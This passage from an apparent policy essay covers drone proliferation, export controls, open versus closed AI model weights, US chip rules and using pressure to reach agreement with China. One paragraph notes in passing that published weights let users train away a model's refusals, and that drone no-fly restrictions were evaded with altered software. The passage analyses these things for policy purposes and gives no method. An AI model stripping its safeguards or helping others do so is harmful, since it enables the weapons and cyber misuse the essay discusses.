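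It would be harder to carry out than Resolution 1540 because the materials are ordinary. Manufacturers can refuse suspicious orders or limit what their drones do. In 2017 the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using them to drop grenades. Users could get around the restriction with altered software or by building their own drones from parts.

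Export controls on components have similar gaps. When Ukrainian investigators took apart an Iranian Shahed-136 drone, 40 of the 52 components they could trace appeared to come from American companies, according to an assessment CNN obtained in 2023, even though Iran had been under sanctions for decades. Controls on common electronics can't keep a group from building a few drones, but they can make it harder to build a thousand, because that takes money, workshops and middlemen, and large orders attract attention. Governments can restrict explosives and long-range engines more effectively, because these have fewer innocent buyers.

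Customs checks can't stop the software from spreading. YOLO, a program that finds people and vehicles in video, has been free to download for about a decade. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, said in 2020 that he had given up computer vision research because of its military uses and its effect on privacy, but by then he couldn't take the program back. Keeping the latest frontier models closed would do little to stop a group that wants a drone to home in on people.

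It matters more for cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, where greater general ability may make a difference. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users who make them. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, train away the refusals and keep using the model even if the company changes its mind. Most of the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so Epoch AI's estimate of seven months also roughly indicates how far open models lag behind. That estimate is an average, and the gap can be much wider or narrower at any moment.

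Suppose a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals. If open models catch up seven months later, defenders have that long to use the closed model to find and repair the flaws. This may be enough for software that updates itself, but hospitals can run old equipment for years. A delay is even less useful against biological weapons, since people can't protect themselves against every possible disease in seven months.

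Chip controls hardly affect such users. Someone who wants to run a large open model may need only a few expensive chips, far fewer than the 750 at which the new American rule applies. The same rule repealed the previous administration's control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, but that control had exempted open models and nobody had enforced it. Even if Washington now restricted what American companies could publish, the best open models would still come largely from China, so keeping dangerous abilities out of open models requires Beijing's help.

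### Pressure as a way to reach agreement

Several of these forms of pressure depend on somebody's cooperation. The United States needs data centre owners in Malaysia to say who their customers are. A state that threatens sabotage has to reach some understanding with its rival about which projects would provoke an attack, even if neither signs anything. Pressure can slow a holdout without its consent, but it is a poor way to make the holdout prove that it has stopped.

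Deploying weapons while offering to limit them can sometimes get a rival to negotiate. In 1979 the NATO allies announced that they would put new American missiles in Western Europe and offered to negotiate limits on such weapons. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in 1983, when the first missiles arrived. It returned in 1985, and the 1987 INF Treaty eliminated the missiles on both sides. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then, so the missiles may not have been the only reason for the agreement. But they gave the West something to trade, and Moscow could see exactly what it would get in return for giving up its own.

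American chip policy has been less clear about the trade. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, but he didn't ask for any limit on Chinese AI. The November rule came out as he left for China, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. The two leaders then reached their understanding on military AI, but there is no public evidence that China gave up anything to have the rule relaxed. If Beijing concludes that the controls will stay whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions and a strong reason to build its own chips.

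The United States could offer a more specific exchange, in which Chinese companies could rent more computing power in data centres where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. BIS could allow this because it considers licences case by case. China would get legal access to chips that it now has to smuggle or do without. The United States would learn more about Chinese training runs than it can under an embargo, and inspectors could start with the customer records that suppliers must now collect. The offer would not cover chips inside China, and it will be worth less to China as Chinese factories improve.
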